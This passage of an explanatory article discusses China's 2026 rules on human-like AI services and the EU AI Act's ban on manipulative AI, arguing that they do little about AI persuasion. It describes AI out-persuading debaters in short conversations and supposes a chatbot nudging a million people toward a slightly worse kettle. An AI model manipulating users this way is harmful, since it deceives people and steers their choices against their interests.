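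China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and for a human to take over when a user threatened suicide. ByteDance and Alibaba changed their products in response before the rules took effect, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026).

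These measures address dependence and the illusion of talking to a person, but they would do little about persuasion. The conversations in which AI beat the debaters lasted a median of 14 minutes, so a reminder after two or three hours would never have appeared. Telling people at the start that they are talking to an AI probably wouldn't help much either, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

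The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing the problem. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator would struggle to apply this ban to a chatbot that nudges a million people towards a slightly worse kettle, because each person loses only a few dollars.
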